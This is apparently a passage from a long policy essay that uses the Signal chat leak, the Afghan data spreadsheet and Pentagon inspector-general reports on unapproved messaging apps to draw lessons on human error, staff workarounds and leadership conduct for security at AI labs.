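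Signal could not mark Goldberg as an outsider, because a consumer app has no record of who works for the government. It has since added labels that appear beside a member's name, such as "Coach" in a football team's chat. Berman (2026) announced them in March 2026 in *Label yourself* and explained that people can create labels only for themselves. An organiser therefore cannot use one to mark a guest. Signal's *Group Member Labels* suggests giving other people nicknames instead, but only the person who sets a nickname can see it. Signal also lets a group's administrator restrict who can add members. That is sensible for a secret conversation, but Waltz would still have been the one adding members.

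Nothing in the published chat suggests that anybody else was responsible for checking the members against the people the principals had named. The senior officials present all had the same good reason not to query the initials, which was that the national security adviser had set up the group. If each of the 17 had a 10% chance of asking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would have asked would be 83%, but their shared reason for not asking makes that figure too high. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a task to one another, may also have played a part, although nobody has published interviews showing what the members thought.

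### Whether checking identities would have helped

Signal checks that users control their phone numbers, but it never establishes their names or jobs. *SOAP* (2024), which proposes another method of authentication, describes how this check normally works. A new user receives a one-time code by text message and types it in. Signal's server then links the phone number to the user's public encryption key and gives the key to other users.

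An attacker who takes over somebody's phone number can register a new key and pose as that person. To detect this, two users can compare a "safety number", a code the app derives from both their keys, by scanning it from each other's screens or reading it out over another channel. If the codes match, neither user is talking to an impostor.

Goldberg was using his own phone, number and key, and was not impersonating anyone. The only false item was the name on Waltz's contact card. If Waltz had compared codes with Goldberg, the codes would have matched. Waltz would have discovered the error only if he had asked the real Hughes to hold up his phone, or had heard an unfamiliar voice while reading out the digits. Checking every pair of people in a group of 19 would take 171 comparisons.

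People rarely manage to compare safety numbers even once without help. Vaziripour and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, asked 36 pairs of participants to find and complete the equivalent check in WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. An average of 14% succeeded when told only about possible threats, compared with 79% when also told why the check mattered, though it took them a long time. *SOAP* reviewed several such studies and concluded that many users cannot compare safety numbers correctly and, more importantly, don't want to. One of those studies had recruited educated people comfortable with technology and told them to make the comparison.

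These experiments tested whether people could verify one contact, not whether they would notice a stranger in a group, so they are only indirect evidence about the Signal chat. But the participants knew they had something to check, whereas the officials were arguing about whether to bomb Yemen, and nothing on their screens prompted them to inspect the list of members.

### How common the error is

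Sending information to the wrong person is one of the most common ways to lose it. In the last three months of 2024, misdirected email was the most common type of incident that organisations reported to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), making up 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). Total reports have since risen from 12,412 in 2024/25 to 17,431 in 2025/26, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. If the share is still 21%, British organisations now report about 3,700 misdirected emails a year, or ten a day. In Guernsey, emails to the wrong recipient were still the most common type of breach in the first quarter of 2026, according to the ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* (2026).

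The error is much less prominent in the annual breach report from Verizon, the American telecoms company. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and attributes 8% of them to "miscellaneous errors". That category includes lost devices, badly configured storage and misdelivery, which is Verizon's term for data that reaches the wrong recipient. The full report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), lists misdelivery among the three most common errors.

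The gap between the two sets of figures mostly reflects who collects them. British law obliges organisations to report breaches of personal data, so the ICO hears about mistakes such as a letter sent to a patient's old address. Verizon gathers its cases from investigators, insurers and police forces, whom companies tend to call when criminals have broken in. The share of errors in its reports has fallen from 25% to 12% to 8% over three years, but that doesn't mean people have become more careful. Verizon wrote that errors caused breaches slightly more often than in the year before; other kinds of breach grew faster.

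Neither source has much data on secrets like those of an AI lab. In Verizon's data, 98% of the breaches caused by error exposed personal data, and only 16% exposed internal company information. Companies have to tell a regulator when they expose a customer's address, but generally not when they send a training recipe to the wrong person. The ICO (2024) also cautions that its figures include only incidents that organisations discovered and reported.

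Verizon found that developers and system administrators, along with ordinary users, most often cause these errors. Ordinary users are far more numerous, but developers and administrators usually have access to more data, so their errors can do more harm. At an AI lab, they are also the most likely to have access to the systems around the weights.

### The Afghan spreadsheet

In the Signal case, the officials knew what they were sending but not who would receive it. A British soldier made the opposite error in February 2022, when he emailed a spreadsheet to its intended recipient outside government. The spreadsheet came from a scheme to relocate Afghans who had worked with British forces. He thought it covered about 150 applicants, but hidden rows contained thousands more, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*. UK Parliament's *Data security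 across government* puts the number of people affected at 18,700.

The Ministry of Defence found out eighteen months later, when an Afghan who had received the file threatened to publish it on Facebook. The government obtained a court order that kept the leak secret until July 2025 and set up a secret relocation scheme for people on the list. Rowe reported in *MPs on Afghan data breach* that the leak exposed thousands of Afghans to possible Taliban reprisals and cost taxpayers an estimated £850 million.

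Two parliamentary committees put most of the blame on the ministry. The House of Commons Defence Committee found in July 2026 that the leak was "not simply an individual mistake but a foreseeable systemic failure", according to *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026). The causes it listed included unsuitable tools, weak procedures and too little training, according to *MoD breach was foreseeable failure that left Afghans in danger, say MPs* (Vibe 107.6). The chair of the Public Accounts Committee had already said in 2025 that the ministry ignored the warning from its 2021 data breaches, which were serious enough to report to the ICO.

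The soldier could have reread the address and the visible rows ten times without finding the problem, and if the White House's account is true, Waltz could have done the same with Hughes's name. Both needed a different view of the same information. Bancroft reported in The Independent that the spreadsheet had 33,000 lines, which is 220 for every applicant the soldier thought he was sending. A warning that showed the number of lines before he sent the email would have been hard to misread. After this and similar leaks, the ICO advised organisations to convert spreadsheets to a simpler format before disclosing them, because the conversion can reveal hidden data.

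Other public bodies have made mistakes similar to the ministry's. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a spreadsheet with hidden staff data when answering a freedom of information request, and the ICO fined it £750,000. A London borough similarly released a file containing 35 hidden workbooks and left it exposed for more than two years. *Beyond cyber* (2025), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, discusses these two cases alongside the Afghan one. In all three, staff needed to share some information and unknowingly shared more.

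### Nine errors a year

None of these statistics measure the chance that a particular addition or message will go wrong, because nobody counts the ones that go right. A hypothetical example can still show how rare mistakes accumulate.

Suppose a lab sets up 500 sensitive groups a year, each the size of the Signal group. At 18 additions per group, organisers would make 9,000 additions a year. If one in every 1,000 brings in the wrong person, the lab should expect nine errors a year. An employee who organises one group a year would make such an error about once every 56 years, and could reasonably assume it won't happen to them.

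A check that catches 90% of the errors reduces the expected number to 0.9 a year. If the errors are independent, the lab still has a 59% chance of at least one in any given year. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors would reduce the expected number to 0.09 a year, or about one error every eleven years.

The calculation for the second check holds only if that check can catch errors the first one missed. If the organiser and a colleague each approve the invitation by looking at the same name, "Brian Hughes", the lab has in effect done only one check.

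The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. At one error in 10,000 additions, the lab would expect 0.9 errors a year with no check. Most people added by mistake would presumably be colleagues who don't need to be there, rather than journalists or competitors. If one error in ten brought in an outsider, the nine errors would include about one outsider a year. Halving the number of people in each group would roughly halve all these figures, and the only downside for the lab would be some hurt feelings.

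### The same slip in a lab's tools

Labs do much of their work in tools that require a company account, so a stray phone number can't be added. But these tools often allow guests. A lab might share a Slack channel with a cloud provider, or give a contractor a guest account for a project. The usual danger is that a guest who was added for a good reason still has access after the project ends, and people forget they are there. Six months later, an engineer might post the details of a training run in a channel the contractor can still read.

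A link that anyone can open has no member list to check for strangers. Its creator chooses the audience from a menu, often in a hurry, and afterwards a public link may look much like one limited to the team.

Many systems allow an administrator to put one access group inside another. An administrator who gives "evaluation team" access to a folder sees a single familiar name, but that group may contain another one that includes outside testers. The administrator would then give access to people they couldn't see and didn't mean to include. The closest parallel is the Afghan spreadsheet, in which hidden rows were shared by mistake.

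Public code repositories combine the two problems, since anyone can see them and a release can easily include something that should have stayed private. In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link in a GitHub repository so that outsiders could download image-recognition models, but the link opened the entire storage account. The security company Wiz, which disclosed the case in September 2023, found 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords, backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said that none of the data came from customers.

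One line of text in a public place exposed 38 terabytes of files without anyone at Microsoft having to send them. That is enough space for nineteen copies of a 2-terabyte model, though the files were not frontier model weights and Wiz found them before any known thief did. Verizon notes that security researchers are usually the ones who discover badly configured storage of this kind, and that nobody knows how often people with worse intentions have found it first and secretly copied the data.

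### Which remedies would have worked

Tying membership to a staff directory is the strongest remedy for Waltz's error. If a group accepts only current employees, a journalist's number can't join it, whatever name the organiser's phone gives that number. This works even when nobody is paying attention, but it fails when the directory is out of date or the wrong person is another employee. It would not have stopped the soldier from sending the Afghan spreadsheet, because he deliberately chose an outside recipient. A lab that works with contractors and outside testers will also need exceptions, and the person deciding each one can make a mistake.

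Labels can help with those exceptions. A tool that records which company each account belongs to could show every member the word "external" beside a guest's name, which would have given the other officials a reason to ask about "JG". Reading a label takes less effort than comparing safety numbers, but if half the channels at a lab contain a guest, staff will soon stop noticing it. A warning that appears only when somebody is about to post a file or a password to a channel with outsiders would probably work better than a permanent label.

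A short delay before a message goes out gives the sender time to cancel it. This helps people who notice a mistake just after pressing send, as often happens with email. It would not have helped Waltz, who by the White House's account noticed nothing until The Atlantic published its story eleven days after he created the group. No practical delay would have covered the eighteen months the Ministry of Defence took to notice its mistake.

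Slaughter and May recommend a second reviewer for riskier disclosures, and software that compares an email's recipients with the sender's past habits. Similar software might have flagged Goldberg's number, since Waltz had apparently never called it. To catch the error, a human reviewer would have needed to see the number itself, or a staff record linked to it, instead of the name on Waltz's screen. At one minute each, reviewing all 9,000 additions in the example above would take 150 hours a year, which is easily manageable for a company the size of a frontier lab. Boredom is a harder problem, because a reviewer who has approved 999 correct additions is less alert when checking the thousandth. Labs could save human review for outsiders and the most sensitive groups, and rely on the directory for everyone else.

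Slaughter and May also suggest that internal emails link to a document with restricted access instead of attaching a copy. Someone added to the conversation by mistake then can't read the document without separate access. If Hegseth had posted only a pointer to Kurilla's email, which was on the secret network, Goldberg would have learned that a plan existed but not the launch times. A lab can share training recipes and credentials the same way, and it can withdraw access after discovering a mistake.

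The rule is inconvenient for anyone who wants to read the document on a phone while travelling. All of these measures also require staff to use a system the organisation controls. The officials used Signal even though it had no connection to a government directory and nobody reviewed its invitations.

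## Why people use unapproved channels

The usual excuse for using an unapproved messaging app at work, that nothing else was practical, doesn't fit Hegseth well. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that he could have given the other officials the same updates over approved systems in his secure room. It also reported that a personal communicator, on duty at all times, can connect him immediately to senior officials by voice or text anywhere in the world.

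Better equipment alone can't solve the problem, since a person with that much help still chose Signal. But hardly anyone else has a specialist on call, and the same office had earlier found that military staff used unapproved apps because nobody had given them the equipment for the job.

### What Signal offered

The group included people from the White House, the State, Treasury and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, and they were not all at their desks. Vance was at an economic event in Michigan the day he argued for delaying the strikes. On Signal he could make his case to everyone at once from his phone, and the others could reply when they had time. A secure conference call would have required them all to be free at the same time. To read a classified email, each of them would probably have had to get to a suitable terminal.

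Signal was convenient for the officials but not necessary. On the Friday morning, Waltz told the group to look in their "high side inboxes", meaning their accounts on classified networks, for a list of conclusions and tasks. So the officials were already using two systems, a classified one for documents and Signal for discussing them. One official told the inspector general that Hegseth and others used other Signal groups to arrange meetings, answer questions from the press and tell staff to check their official email.

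People can easily start sharing secrets in a group chat set up for scheduling, because the right people are already in it and answer quickly. Many unapproved channels probably become dangerous this way. Somebody creates a group on a consumer app to arrange a meeting, and two days later it is the fastest way to tell everyone about a strike, without anyone having to decide to discuss strike plans there.

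Hegseth wanted access to his personal phone at work, but Pentagon rules kept phones out of his office suite. At his request, the team responsible for his secure communications left the phone outside and connected it by cable to a keyboard, mouse and monitor so he could use it from inside. They installed the system on 27 February 2025, sixteen days before the strikes, and officials removed it by late April. Hegseth said he wanted it for non-official messages. The inspector general could not determine whether it met the department's security requirements.

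The Pentagon has approved mobile devices for classified information, but people are unlikely to choose them over their own phones if the devices are slow or can't be found. Katherine Arrington, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the inspector general in September 2025 that senior leaders had access to a small number of devices that handle more than one level of classification, and that her office was still looking for ways to improve their performance. Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024) reported that European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's IT support agency had not kept an accurate inventory of their classified devices.

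### Seven earlier reports

The companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), covers the department-wide problem. It summarises seven earlier reports, published between March 2021 and October 2024, on staff who used unapproved messaging systems. Those reports made 48 recommendations, of which 22 were still open on 24 September 2025.

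The reasons varied. When the Covid-19 pandemic sent staff home, some parts of the department had not tested whether their systems could support everyone, and people turned to unauthorised video apps and their own laptops. Regional commands that needed to talk to foreign militaries found that the department's tools did not meet all their needs and that some of their partners had trouble using them. Elsewhere, staff could download whatever they liked from public app stores onto their work phones, and some offices offered them messaging apps with known security risks. Some people used an outside app because it seemed secure. One of the seven reports concerned a senior official, Brett Goldstein, who used an unapproved app and condoned its use by his staff.

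The DoD Office of Inspector General sorted the open recommendations by subject, counting some more than once. Fourteen concerned policies and procedures, ten concerned known vulnerabilities, five training, four risk assessments and two equipment. Equipment was not necessarily the least important cause, since recommendations about it may be quicker to close. A command can just buy phones, while a department-wide policy has to go through many offices.

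Officials disagreed about what the problem was. The inspector general wanted the department to add the risks of outside messaging apps to its annual cybersecurity training. Arrington refused, saying another required course already covered them. The Pentagon's intelligence and security office cited a survey in which 96% of the responding parts of the department said their leaders and staff knew the risks of using outside websites and apps for unapproved information and were trained in them. The office concluded that people knew the rules and were not following them.

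The 96% figure is weak because representatives answered for whole organisations and had an obvious reason to say yes. But the conclusion is probably right. The department had issued at least ten policies and memos on the subject since 2015, and another is unlikely to change what people do if those did not.

Nobody knows how many people in the department use such apps for work. The inspector general asked the intelligence and security office to find out. The office replied that use was probably widespread, but that it could not search private phones without consent or legal process. It also did not expect a staff survey to be approved or to produce useful answers. Instead, it offered to ask the heads of each part of the department two questions, tentatively in 2027. One was whether they knew if their staff were using such apps for official business. The office would include a note telling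 them not to ask their staff directly, which would probably make it hard for them to answer reliably. The inspector general replied that the plan was neither timely nor sufficient.

### The supply hub in Romania

The clearest case of staff lacking proper tools comes from a logistics hub in Romania through which the United States sent military equipment to Ukraine. The full report on the hub, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2024), is classified, but the companion report summarizes it.

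Members of US Air Forces in Europe at the hub had to track shipments and coordinate their movement. They mishandled classified and sensitive data by sending official information over public networks, using their own devices and unapproved messaging apps. The inspector general attributed this to two failures by their command, which had not given them the equipment to do the work through approved systems and had not told them which details of this mission were classified.

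The staff in Romania had neither secure phones nor guidance on which details were most sensitive, and the shipments presumably kept coming. Each failure would have made the other worse. Guidance might have helped staff keep the most sensitive details off ordinary phones. Even without it, they could have treated everything as secret and done no harm if they had secure phones.

The inspector general recommended that the command review its classification guidance, supply the equipment and add the lessons to its annual training. By September 2025 the inspector general had checked that the command carried out all three recommendations and had closed them, but this doesn't show that staff stopped using the apps. The Army-led group that coordinated military aid to Ukraine provides somewhat better evidence. A follow-up review in October 2024 found that the group had improved its practices and had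 written procedures that named the approved systems and ruled out the others, but four of the review's five recommendations were still open a year later.

The Air Force staff in Romania and Hegseth at Fort McNair committed the same violation, but Hegseth had everything the Romania hub lacked. The staff broke the rule because following it would have stopped their work, so giving them phones was a sensible remedy. A lab that finds an employee using an unapproved app therefore needs to know what the employee would have used instead before deciding whether to buy something or have a serious conversation.

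### An exception with no clear owner

The Pentagon's rule allows for emergencies. Under DoD Instruction 8170.01, staff may use a personal account for official business only if three conditions all hold:

- the use is for an emergency or another critical mission need
- official means of communication are unavailable, impractical or unreliable
- the use is in the interest of the department or the government.

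Hegseth could argue for the first and third, since the strikes were plainly important and the other officials had a use for the news, but he could not argue for the second.

The Air Force staff in Romania could have argued that they met all three conditions, at least at first. But an exception for emergencies is a poor basis for months of routine work. If a team needs the exception every day, the official system doesn't suit the job, and someone senior should know about it.

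It is less clear who can approve an outside app for official use. The instruction lets the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the department's components do this, but provides no procedure. In October 2023 the chief information officer issued a memo that created one and gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer. The March 2025 version of the instruction omitted both the procedure and the fact that a component head's approval was not final. Arrington agreed that the documents were confusing and promised to make them consistent.

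Older memos add to the confusion. One from 2016 suggested that a personal account might be justified if the official one would substantially delay "purely administrative communications". The instruction, by contrast, forbids using personal accounts for convenience. It also protects all "nonpublic" information, which the department defines as anything it has not cleared for release. Taken literally, that includes the time of a routine meeting. People who break a rule this broad to arrange such a meeting get used to breaking it, and the rule doesn't help them notice when they have moved on to more sensitive information, such as launch times.

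An AI lab will need exceptions too. Suppose a cloud provider's network fails at night and takes down the shared chat channel. The engineers on both sides will find another way to talk within minutes. They may use an approved backup channel if the lab has named someone on duty who can approve one and has said what must never go into it, but they will use whatever is on their phones if approval has to wait for a committee's next meeting.

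### Research on workarounds

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They found that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the organisation. The "budget" is the amount of trouble an employee will accept for the sake of security, and compliance falls off beyond that limit.

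A set of slides on this work, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that the burden employees perceive in complying matters more than the measured time it takes, and that this burden accumulates across tasks. A new rule can therefore cause people to break an old one.

Suppose an engineer will put up with 20 minutes of security work a day. Logging in to systems takes 5 minutes and requesting access to data takes 10. The lab then introduces a secure but clumsy tool for messaging suppliers, which adds another 10. The total is now 5 minutes over the engineer's limit, so they have to save time. They might go back to texting the suppliers, or they might keep using the new tool and borrow a colleague's account instead of requesting access. In the second case, the lab would see that everyone had adopted the messaging tool, but the lab's overall security could be worse than before.

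People don't literally keep accounts like this, and seventeen interviews can't establish how large anyone's budget is, but a much larger study supports the general idea. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. In sessions of about 50 minutes, interviewers asked employees about their experience of the company's security policies and did not press them to confess to anything.

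All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 said that security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 described getting around such obstacles in ways the company had not prescribed. Forty-seven complained that the measures slowed their work. One person copied files using an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it, which "isn't perfect but it's quicker". Another had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension to get it past the company's filter.

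Kirlappos and colleagues called this behaviour "shadow security" to distinguish it from indifference. The employee with the memory stick tried to protect the data by deleting it. But the people who devised these precautions weren't security experts. Deleted files are often recoverable, so anyone who later found the stick might have been able to read them.

Thirteen of the interviewees mentioned people using a colleague's account because it took so long to get their own. One new team member got access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Account sharing should worry an AI lab more than the memory stick, because even someone who shares an account for a good reason has to send the password or token to a colleague, probably by message, and the lab then can't tell which of them is using it.

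Managers did little to stop this. They decided who got access to what, and 57 interviewees said they learned about security by talking with their manager or colleagues. The three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Each team worked out its own rules, and several people who had reported problems said their reports had no effect.

The numbers are rough. The participants answered an advertisement in a company newsletter, so people with a grievance or a particular interest in security may have been more likely to volunteer. But the head of security had invited the researchers, so employees might well have left out their worst workarounds. Angela Sasse was an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent. A third analysis, *Comply or die is dead*, drew on interviews with 126 employees and also pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive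 work.

The compliance budget describes Hegseth better than shadow security does, since it allows for a person who finds even a small delay too much trouble. People resort to shadow security when they think they cannot comply, and he could have complied by turning to the specialist beside him.

### What encryption leaves open

The officials had reason to trust Signal. Ordinary text messages have no end-to-end encryption, so a phone company, or a spy inside its network, can read them. Signal is much safer for someone whose only alternative is texting. But Hegseth could have used a network that the government had built for secrets, which was more secure than Signal.

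The White House has defended Signal as an approved app that comes installed on government phones. The Pentagon's intelligence and security office told the inspector general that the department allows such apps on its phones, but "for personal use only". Both statements can be true, which probably explains some of the confusion, since an employee who finds an app on an employer-issued phone could reasonably assume that it is there for work.

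In 2021 the same office warned staff not to post nonpublic information even in closed social media groups whose members all had a right to see it. It argued that outsiders often break into such platforms and that the information sits on servers the government doesn't control. This argument is good against many services but weaker against Signal, because its servers cannot decrypt the messages they relay.

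Signal is most vulnerable on the devices at each end of a conversation. A personal phone runs dozens of other apps, goes everywhere with its owner and joins whatever wireless network is available. Spyware on the phone can read a message once Signal has decrypted it.

An attacker may not need spyware to read someone's Signal messages. Signal lets people link a computer or tablet to their account by scanning a code with their phone, and the linked device then receives their messages too. An attacker can link their own computer by persuading someone to scan the wrong code, perhaps by presenting it as a group invitation. The victim's phone keeps working normally, and although the app's settings list the extra device, the victim has to think of looking there. Somebody can also expose messages by adding the wrong person to a group, as happened in the Signal case.

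An organisation also loses control of a conversation that moves to an outside app. If a lab learns that a token has leaked on its own system, it can delete the message, remove the guest who shouldn't be there and check who opened the channel. On Signal, it has to ask its employees for help with all of this. Disappearing messages protect the owner of a stolen phone, but they also make it harder to find out what leaked. The Pentagon's investigators had to get the strike timetable from a magazine, and a lab whose secrets leaked to a thief would have no such source.

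### How the problem could arise at an AI lab

The two court cases involving former OpenAI staff are weak evidence about everyday workarounds, because neither involves someone trying to finish work faster. The closest evidence about that motive comes from the Pentagon and the companies above.

Staff are most likely to use unapproved channels when they work with other organisations. A lab's staff need to talk to cloud providers, chip suppliers and outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Each organisation has its own approved tools, and these may not connect. The regional commands had the same problem with foreign militaries. An evaluator who can't open the lab's secure workspace on the first morning of a two-week test may well ask an engineer to send the instructions, and perhaps the access token, by Signal. The engineer may breach security by agreeing, because they have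 a deadline and want the test to succeed.

Personal phones are a related problem. On-call engineers need to receive alerts at night, and many would rather not carry a second phone. Kirlappos and colleagues met an employee who carried two company laptops because neither allowed every task the job required. They warned that people in this position may give up and travel with only the laptop with the widest access, which is the worst one to lose. An engineer with two phones could make the same choice.

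A personal account with an AI chatbot is also an unapproved channel, even though there may be no person on the other end. If a training run crashes, an engineer might paste the error log into a chatbot to find the cause. The log may contain file paths, details of the training method or a working access token. Using the lab's own internal system for this might be acceptable, but using a personal account with another company sends the log to a competitor's servers. The engineer may think of this as looking something up rather than sending a message, so a rule about messaging apps might not come to mind.

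Recruiting is different because the employee has a legitimate reason to avoid the employer's systems. People don't want to discuss a rival's job offer on a work account, so the conversation moves to a private app, where the recruiter asks what the candidate has been working on. A truthful answer could disclose a good deal about a training method, even if the recruiter isn't seeking that information. A better messaging tool from the lab wouldn't help, because candidates wouldn't use it for these conversations. The lab can only tell its researchers in advance what they may say about their work, ideally in enough detail that they can give a decent interview without improvising.

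The same reasoning limits how far a lab should go in policing private phones. An employee may want to speak to a lawyer, a doctor or a journalist without the employer listening. A lab that tried to monitor every private conversation would probably lose some of its most valued employees, and the rest would buy a second phone to avoid the monitoring.

### Bans and better tools

A ban works best when a lab can enforce it and the approved alternative is about as easy to use. A lab can block personal chatbot accounts and file-sharing sites on company laptops, and most staff will have little reason to object if it also provides a good internal chatbot. But if the internal one is much worse, some will photograph their screens and ask the chatbot on their phones. The ban would then look successful in the lab's records, because traffic from the laptops had stopped, even though staff were still using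 personal chatbots.

Few complaints therefore don't show that security rules are working well. Kirlappos and colleagues recommended that organisations measure how security rules affect people's work after introducing them, instead of taking silence for agreement. A lab could time how long it takes to give an outside evaluator access, from the first request to the first successful login. If access takes three days but tests begin on the first day, somebody is using another route. The lab could also count requests for exceptions. If a lab with two thousand staff receives none in a year, either its messaging system meets everyone's needs, which is unlikely, or employees have stopped asking.

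Discipline alone has a practical limit, because an organisation can't punish half its staff for breaking a rule, and punishing a few looks arbitrary. People also become less willing to report a mistake when the report reveals that they were using a forbidden app. An engineer who posts a token in the wrong Signal group has to admit both to the leak and to using Signal to get the token cancelled. It would make sense for a lab to treat prompt reporting as more important than the choice of app, at least the first time.

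Everyday workarounds also help thieves go unnoticed. Kirlappos and colleagues noted that widespread non-compliance creates noise that makes signs of an attack hard to detect. If hundreds of engineers upload files to personal Dropbox accounts so they can work at home, a thief's upload looks like all the others. It would stand out if the lab gave engineers a convenient alternative. Labs therefore have a strong reason to provide better tools even if they believe their honest employees are careful enough.

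The Pentagon has begun to move in that direction. The inspector general recommended that it provide easy-to-use tools that support group conversations, handle different levels of classification, keep proper records and work on mobile devices, including those of people outside the department. Such a tool would be close to Signal with record-keeping and classification handling added. Arrington partly agreed, and conceded that existing tools did not fully meet the commands' need to exchange unclassified messages with allies. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in 'Signalgate' aftermath* (2025) reported that her office had been working on instant messaging at various classification levels since the leak became public, but that few details were public.

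The department's components may let staff use their own phones for work, provided that they handle protected but unclassified information only in apps the department manages and keep classified information off the phones entirely. A lab could similarly let engineers receive alerts and arrange meetings in a company-run app on a personal phone, while keeping credentials and training recipes off the phone. The limit on content matters because such an app would not protect against spyware on the phone.

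Some inconvenience should stay. No interface could make it safe to read a strike plan in a restaurant, and copying a frontier model's weights should be slow and irritating. But if a lab makes it equally irritating to book a meeting room or ask a supplier about a cable, it uses up its employees' patience on things that don't matter. Beautement and colleagues advised organisations to spend the compliance budget where compliance matters most. For a lab, this would mean removing many small rules so that staff still have patience left when they reach the systems that hold the weights.

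## How leaders' conduct changes what staff do

Employees learn which rules are worth following from what their managers do as well as from the written policy. A leader can therefore weaken security without personally mishandling a secret, by breaking a rule in front of staff, having them set up an exception to it, or rewarding speed and excusing senior people who skip precautions.

### A director who preferred Signal

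The Pentagon had investigated a leader's use of Signal four years before the Yemen strikes. In June 2019, Brett Goldstein became director of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon unit of software developers with private-sector experience. Between March and June 2020, the department's hotline received thirty complaints about him, mostly anonymous and generally about how he treated his staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2021) did not uphold the complaints about his treatment of staff. But investigators who searched his messages found that he had been giving subordinates his Signal number and encouraging them to use it. He sent some of these invitations on Slack, which the department had approved for the unit's official business.

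Eleven subordinates said they had used Signal to discuss official information with Goldstein and other colleagues. They generally thought Signal was more secure than their government phones or the approved tools. Five of the eleven described a perception that people in the unit used it for classified or sensitive matters. Four described a perception that people used it to avoid the rules on keeping records and releasing them to the public. One thought the purpose was to be able to "deny the existence of a communication". Three said the deputy director had also contacted them on Signal about official business, including personnel matters.

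These figures describe what people believed. The investigators did not conclude that Goldstein had discussed classified information on Signal or meant to evade the records rules, and he said he used it for unclassified matters. The eleven were the witnesses, out of 38, who said they used the app, so five out of eleven is not a share of the whole unit. Still, an employee who thinks the boss uses an app to avoid leaving records is likely to take the records rules less seriously, even if the boss has an innocent reason.

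Goldstein knew that Signal was unauthorised, but he had used it since the start of his tenure. He told investigators that he was trying to get it approved for some parts of the department, and an email from March 2020 shows that officials were discussing the idea and worrying about the app's ability to delete messages. On 18 March 2020, the chief information officer's staff sent senior officials, including Goldstein, a list of dos and don'ts to pass on to their own staff. One of the don'ts was using outside instant messaging apps to share the department's information, which Goldstein was already doing with his staff.

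The eleven might have used Signal without the director's encouragement, since they trusted it, as many people in technology do. But staff find it harder to refuse when a director encourages it. An employee who uses only the approved tool may miss messages that colleagues send on Signal, and few people want to explain to their boss why they are hard to reach.

Hegseth's other Signal groups put staff in a similar position. Eight officials told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that he had used Signal on his personal phone for official business outside the Houthi group, and five described several additional groups. One member of "Defense Team Huddle," who belonged to the group on a personal phone, said that Hegseth occasionally used it to assign work, such as drafting a directive or checking whether a social media post was correct. An employee who receives an assignment this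 way has to ask the secretary of defense to resend it through an approved channel or join in the violation, and most would probably just do the work. The investigators never obtained these groups' messages, so the details depend on the officials' testimony.

### Exceptions that staff have to build

Some leaders want exceptions that they need staff to carry out. Hegseth raised the idea of a cable that would let him use his personal phone from inside his Pentagon office. His junior military assistant requested the system and oversaw its installation, and his communications team built it. That team belongs to the office of the chief information officer, which is responsible for the department's digital security policies and their enforcement. Some of the people best placed to object therefore worked for the office that had to carry out the secretary's idea.

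Hegseth described this as the proper way to do it. He said in his statement that he had asked whether access was possible and that the team had "prepared a compliant solution", and the team agreed that it met the rules. He added that, as he understood it, his predecessor Lloyd Austin had broken security protocols by keeping a personal phone in the secure room, but gave no evidence. The inspector general could not confirm that the link was compliant, because the team supplied photographs but investigators never saw the system working.

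Even if the link met every rule about phones in secure rooms, it made it easier for Hegseth to break another rule. The ban kept the phone's microphone and camera out of the office, but the cable let him use Signal inside. He said the link was for non-official messages, but the eight officials said he also used the phone for official ones. When the head of the department asks a specialist whether something is possible, the specialist may truthfully say yes without saying whether it is wise.

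Exceptions can also outlast the leaders who wanted them. The Defense Digital Service's charter allowed its director to request waivers from policies that would delay its work, but each waiver needed approval from the part of the department that had issued the policy. Two former directors wrote and signed their own waivers instead, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024), which does not name them. The auditors obtained three such waivers, dated between 2017 and 2020, which together set aside seven policies, including the ban on outside messaging services. When the auditors asked why nobody had followed the proper process, the unit's lawyer said that precedent had essentially established the power, because the first director had issued one waiver and the next had issued two similar ones.

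The unit then used the waived tools for unclassified information that the government must still protect. The auditors listed six of the unit's most used cloud services. The department had approved only one for such information and had not authorised three at all. The unit was still using software and cloud services in violation of policy when the auditors reported in May 2024, about seven years after the first waiver.

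One former director also approved a text messaging app for another part of the department, without the authority to do so, and required its users to set their messages to delete automatically. The director kept no record of the approval, so other officials in the unit didn't know about it. A later director withdrew the approval in November 2022, after the inspector general raised the matter.

The Pentagon had created the unit to bring in the methods of private technology companies, and the charter allowed waivers because ordinary rules would sometimes get in the way. An independent official might well have approved some of the directors' waiver requests. But the directors judged their own requests, and nobody outside the unit had assessed the risk.

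An AI lab could easily repeat this. Suppose the head of research wants a temporary copy of a new model on a faster but less protected cluster before a launch. An engineer makes the copy over a weekend, and the launch goes well. Six months later, nobody remembers that the copy was supposed to be temporary, and another team points to it when asking for its own.

### Who faces consequences

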